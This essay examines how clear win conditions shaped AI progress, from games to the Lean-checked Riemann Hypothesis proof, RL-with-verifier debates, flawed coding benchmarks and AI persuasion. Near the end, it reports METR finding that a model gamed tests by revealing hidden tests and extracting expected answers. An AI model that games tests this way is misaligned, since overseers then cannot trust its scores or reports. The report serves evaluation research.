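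| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one kind of definition in the proof and stopped without accepting or rejecting it. Sutherland reports that a newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them when he raised the limit.

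Sutherland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein describes his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). An Anthropic product therefore helped to check an Anthropic proof. But the checkers, not Claude, gave the verdicts, and both mathematicians published their files so that others could repeat the work. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

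The mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident while people were still running the checks. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture reported similar confidence after four years.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions of the proof. One has about 76,000 lines, and the other, which they wrote to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems. The next day, Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the 76,000-line version.

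The original was therefore more than 200 times as long as necessary. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he admitted inflating that number as a joke. The actual figure is about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He also said that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

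Nobody has yet written a complete proof that people can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the bound it depends on. Both explain how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate in the first step, but not why that estimate is true. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent expert has reviewed either in full.

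Others have tried to take the method further. On 29 November Axiom Math announced a Lean proof for a wider class of zeta functions. It assumes three results from the literature without proving them in Lean. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and makes only three such assumptions, but Root.cz notes that people still have to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems.

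There may also be a second proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician made public a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had not finished it. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, said that the draft took a completely different approach and had no major gaps. If it holds up, it will show how far one person could get without AI, though the work took years instead of weeks.

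### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but does not award the prize. The institute says its rules rest on two principles: that a solution is correct, and that mathematicians broadly accept it because they understand it. It also defends the slow pace of its evaluations.

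According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the prize can be awarded no earlier than two years after publication. Alpöge has posted code on his website but has not published a paper, so the two years have probably not started. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

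The prize therefore has a stricter win condition than Lean. Lean accepts a proof if every step is valid, but the institute's rules also require experts to understand it, which no program can check.

### Is an unreadable proof progress?

A correct proof is useful even if nobody can read it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds. The new proof of the version for Dirichlet L-functions removes that condition from the theorems that need only this version. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method for testing whether a number is prime was guaranteed to give the right answer only if that version was true, and the guarantee now holds.

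A checked proof is also easier to improve than an unchecked one. Sernau's team could cut more than 99 per cent of the code and have the kernels confirm that the rest still proved the same theorems. Without a checker, any cut in such a long argument might have introduced an unnoticed mistake.

Critics reply that almost all mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain. Tao said in March that mathematicians value such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or an unknown connection between two areas. Avigad and colleagues similarly think Lean code has little value unless people use it to do more mathematics. They describe an earlier case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a Lean proof of a result about packing spheres. The mathematicians already working on that result found cleaning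 up the code more trouble than starting again.

They also worry that fewer people may be willing to explain proofs if the credit goes to whoever announces a result first, since explaining a proof can take longer than finding one with AI. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Alpöge has said he intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. Maynard told the BBC that he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

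The two sides disagree partly about how quickly people will come to understand the proofs. Experts explained OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in two weeks, but Avigad and colleagues say the written version of its Navier–Stokes proof was still mostly incomprehensible after more than a month. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the shorter code makes the task of understanding it much smaller, but somebody still has to explain why the chain of theta lifts gives the bound.

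## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, people set the win condition before the system made its attempt. The cases differ more in the effort needed to check a result, the use of human examples, and what critics disputed afterwards.

| Case | What decides success | One check | Human examples | Main method | First win over top humans | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
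| Checkers | Opponent has no legal move | Instant, exact | Published openings | Search, endgame databases | 1994, by forfeit | Whether Chinook could have beaten a healthy Tinsley |
| Chess | Checkmate | Instant, exact | Grandmasters' advice | Search on custom chips | 1997, Kasparov | Six games, no rematch |
| Go | Higher score at the end | Instant, exact | Many for AlphaGo, none for AlphaGo Zero | Self-play and search | 2016, Lee Sedol | Later losses to a weak strategy |
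| Poker | Chips won | Instant, exact, but very noisy | None | Regret minimisation and search | 2017, four specialists | Strength of the six-player evidence |
| Stratego | Capturing the flag | Instant, exact | None | Self-play and search | 2025, Niemeijer | How exploitable Ataraxos is |
| Dota 2 | Destroying the main building | Exact, after about 45 minutes of play | None, but hand-set rewards | Self-play | 2019, OG | Few heroes, direct access to game data |
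| StarCraft II | Destroying every building | Exact, after a full match | 971,000 games | Imitation, then a league | 2018, two professionals | Map view and speed of commands |
| Programming contests | Passing hidden tests | Quick, but some wrong programs pass | Human code and text | Language models, many attempts | 2025, ICPC finals | Unequal computing power |
| Mathematical olympiad | Complete proofs | Human judgement, or Lean | Human text and proofs | Language models, some with Lean | None, but claims of full marks in 2026 | Whether the grading was official |
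| Open problems | A new proof or counterexample | From a quick calculation to weeks of expert reading | Human text and proofs | Language models, often with people | 2026, Erdős's distance conjecture | Whether the theorem is the intended one, and who understands the proof |

AlphaGo Zero, Libratus and Ataraxos learned without any human games. The systems in the last three rows started from language models, which had learned from vast amounts of human writing. The checkers for these systems are also slower or less exact than the rules of a board game, so some of the successes came without the most exact checkers.

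### Four ways a clear win condition can help

A clear win condition can label training data without human work. AlphaGo Zero is the best example. It played 4.9 million games in three days, and the rules determined the winner of each one. But labels are of little use when none of the attempts is worth copying. Although StarCraft II has an equally exact win condition, a version of AlphaStar trained without human games was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent.

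A clear win condition can also let a search discard wrong answers. On the first problem of the 2024 mathematical olympiad, AlphaProof used Lean to eliminate 99 per cent of the wrong candidate answers before trying to prove the right one. OpenAI's o1-ioi wrote programs good enough for a gold medal at that year's programming olympiad but could not identify them, because it could check programs against the hidden tests only by using a limited number of submissions.

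*Rethinking Verifiability* helps explain this difference by distinguishing two kinds of problem. For some, a program can check an answer to the problem being solved, as Lean can check a proof. For others, developers have an answer key only to similar problems, which they can use to train a model but which doesn't help the model choose between two answers to a new problem. A task may therefore have a clear win condition during training but none that the system can use afterwards.

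A third possible benefit of a clear win condition is that human judgement no longer limits how good a system can become. Some commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, so a program trained to please them might have learned to avoid it. AlphaGo Zero soon became stronger than a similar network that had learned to imitate human moves. But human graders marked the prose proofs at the 2025 olympiad, and those proofs scored higher than AlphaProof had with Lean a year earlier. People can often recognise a good proof that they could not have found, so human judgement limits a system only when the judges can no longer tell which answer is better.

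Finally, a clear result lets rivals measure how far behind they are. Any developer can use Lean to check their system's proofs on PutnamBench and compare the score with ByteDance's 88 per cent, without hiring graders. But a public ranking can hide weaknesses. In the 2016 computer poker competition, the programs in second and third place were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. This fourth benefit is the hardest to test, since nobody has compared two similar tasks where only one had a public score.

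### Exact rules came decades before the wins

Chess, Go and formal proof had exact rules long before computers did well at them, so the rules alone can't explain when the wins came. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to cross the range of human ability. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from human beginner to superhuman at about 49 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, from 1998 to 2018. That end date is generous to AI, because AlphaStar's 2018 wins came before DeepMind tightened the match conditions.

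AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images in the ImageNet test, according to AI Impacts (2020). The correct labels came from people, not from a formal rule. But the gap between an untrained person and a trained one is much smaller than the gap between a beginner and a world champion, so the short time doesn't show that images were easier than chess.

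The order in which programs reached champion level partly follows the size of the game. *Progress in artificial intelligence* dates champion-level play to 1994 for checkers (about 10³¹ possible games), 1997 for chess (about 10¹²³) and 2017 for shogi (about 10²²⁶). Programs also reached champion level at Othello in 1997, the same year as chess, although Othello has only about 10⁵⁸ possible games, so size is not the whole explanation.

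*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes progress as gradual over some fifty years in chess, and as fairly gradual in Go until AlphaGo's leap. The rules stayed the same, so the improvement had to come from something else. In chess, much of it came from hardware, although better software later made up for slower machines.

In Go, new learning methods mattered more. Self-play had produced excellent backgammon programs in the early 1990s but only weak Go programs for the next two decades. AlphaGo Zero succeeded by adding tree search, better network designs and far more computing power.

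Computers could check formal proofs for decades before they could find many hard ones, and that advance needed language models. AlphaProof depended on a language model to write its practice problems in Lean, and its own network first trained on code and mathematical text.

Programming contests show how much faster recent progress has been. AlphaCode performed like a middling contestant in simulated contests from December 2021, and an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals in 2026. That improvement took about five years, even though hidden tests are a less exact checker than the rules of chess. The comparison with the 49 years for chess is rough, because a middling contestant is already far above a beginner. A clear win condition was not sufficient in any of these cases. Developers also needed better hardware and methods, which the win condition helped them turn into better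 performance.

### Wei's prediction

Wei defines the asymmetry of verification as the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, as with sudoku. The asymmetry can also run the other way, since checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. His prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check rests on five conditions for what counts as easy:

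1. People agree on what a good answer is.
2. A check takes only seconds.
3. Many answers can go through the checker at once.
4. The result tracks the real quality of an answer closely.
5. The checker can rank answers by quality as well as pass or fail them.

Chess meets the first four of these but not the fifth, since a finished game is only a win, a draw or a loss. A single hand of poker fails the fourth, because a bad player often wins it, though averaging over many hands solves the problem. Programs surpassed the best players at both games, so a task does not have to meet all five.

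Graded feedback still helped. OpenAI Five, for example, received rewards for intermediate successes, and Ginsburg's larger model used partial scores on programming olympiad problems.

Wei's prediction also leaves out timing. It would have been just as true of chess in 1950 as in 1990, and would not have helped anyone identify the missing hardware or method. Wei predicts that AI will be harder to train on tasks that are hard to check, but not that it will fail at them, so an AI success at such a task would not refute the prediction. An easily checked task would refute it if people could solve the task but AI could not, even after long and serious effort.

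### Does training against a checker add abilities?

AlphaGo Zero began self-play with random moves, so it must have acquired its skill in training. A language model has learned a lot of mathematics before anyone trains it against a checker. In 2025 researchers began to debate whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Much of the argument concerns methods like the one used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model received one automatic reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. Neither reward depended on the reasoning that led to the answer, yet the model developed habits such as checking and reconsidering its own work.

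Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they came from. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

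For example, suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 60% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it can now solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues also found this pattern during training. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that current training had not led to the kind of new strategies that emerged from self-play in Go. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did solve problems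 its base model could not.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base models' successes were lucky. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once over hundreds of attempts. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model they tested outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

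They also explain how a checker that looks only at answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while faulty reasoning leads there 10 per cent of the time. The average mark is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.9, far above this, and the others average 0.1, below it. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, although some faulty attempts also earn a reward. The argument fails if faulty reasoning reaches the right answer just as often, or if the model never finds the right answer.

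Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on an inexact checker. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning themselves and found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six hard olympiad-style problems, but six problems is a very small sample. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. This is the best evidence that luck does not explain the whole effect. Wen and colleagues, however, point to another study in which a trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems.

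A later experiment supports part of each view. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Training against a checker had raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next word (or part of a word) wherever the two models' top choices differed. Changing only about 4 per cent of the text in this way raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised it to 13.2 per cent.

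Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only sharpens the base model's preferences. They exaggerated those preferences when sampling from the base model, so that a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This brought no consistent gain on the contest problems, so the trained model's particular choices mattered, and the base model would not usually have made them. But the mixed system solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, which suggests that training had also removed some useful variety.

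Although a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. AlphaProof similarly practiced on variants of a hard problem.

Yue, Wen and Zhang's groups all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger systems that won contests in 2026. How much the dispute matters in practice also depends on the task. A base model that succeeds once in 500 tries may be good enough if Lean can check every attempt, but reliability matters more than coverage when a system gets only one attempt and nobody can check it.

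### When a clear score misleads

Developers have long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, to track progress in practical programming. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

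The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9. Some models could pass faulty tasks because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, in some cases word for word. A higher score could therefore come from remembering more answers instead of programming better.

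OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having estimated after an audit that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

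The high scores were a warning. OpenAI's automated review judged 200 tasks to be broken, which left 72.6 per cent that were sound. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed some broken tasks, which contributed at least 7.7 percentage points to its score. By the human reviewers' count of 249 broken tasks, they contributed at least 14.4 points.

Even with sound tests, the score can depend on what counts as a legitimate attempt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, for example, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected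 answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, partly because its test suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR judged from other scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

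Chess software rejects illegal moves, so a player can't win by making one. In a software test, the model may be able to interfere with the checker, and people have to decide afterward which successes to count. In that case the win condition isn't fully fixed in advance, even though the tests still return a clear pass or fail.

### Persuasion without an exact checker

No program can check whether an argument is persuasive the way Lean can check a proof. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion by its average effect on people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so the win condition was clear, but each conversation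 took about 14 minutes and provided so little information that they needed thousands.

The AI systems were ordinary commercial models instructed to rely on information. They shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than random members of the public did and by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, the AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

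As in StarCraft II, the result depended on speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over top debaters who had since practised against it. Ordinary text conversations impose no such limits.

The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. A system trained to increase that effect might therefore learn to make more claims without making sure they were true.

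The systems also persuaded people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable.

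The study is therefore evidence that AI can outperform experts at a task that has no exact checker. Checkers may still have contributed, since developers may have used them to train the same models on mathematics and programming, and some of that training may help with other work.

### Does checkable training help with other work?

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training with verifiers as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes that models learn to reason from demonstrations instead. But a model trained on checkable tasks might still improve at others. To test this, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, trained copies of a small language model in different ways, with 5,000 prompts each.

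One copy was trained on mathematics and rewarded when its final answer matched the known one. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, where its replies were scored by a reward model, a network that has learned from people's preferences to estimate how good a response is. This reward model had no correct answers to compare the replies with. The table shows percentage scores on four tests.

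| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still scored lower than the model trained on conversation, with 30.3 on the conversation test.

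More surprisingly, practice at conversation, with no checker, improved ordinary mathematics and programming almost as much as practice at mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. Practice with the checker still worked better for the hardest mathematics problems, where a plausible answer is more likely to be wrong.

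These results come from small models and short training runs. Another language model judged the conversation test, and it may share some of the reward model's biases, which would exaggerate the benefit of training with a reward model. Yin and colleagues also trained a copy half on mathematics with the checker and half on conversation with the reward model. It scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on the conversation test.
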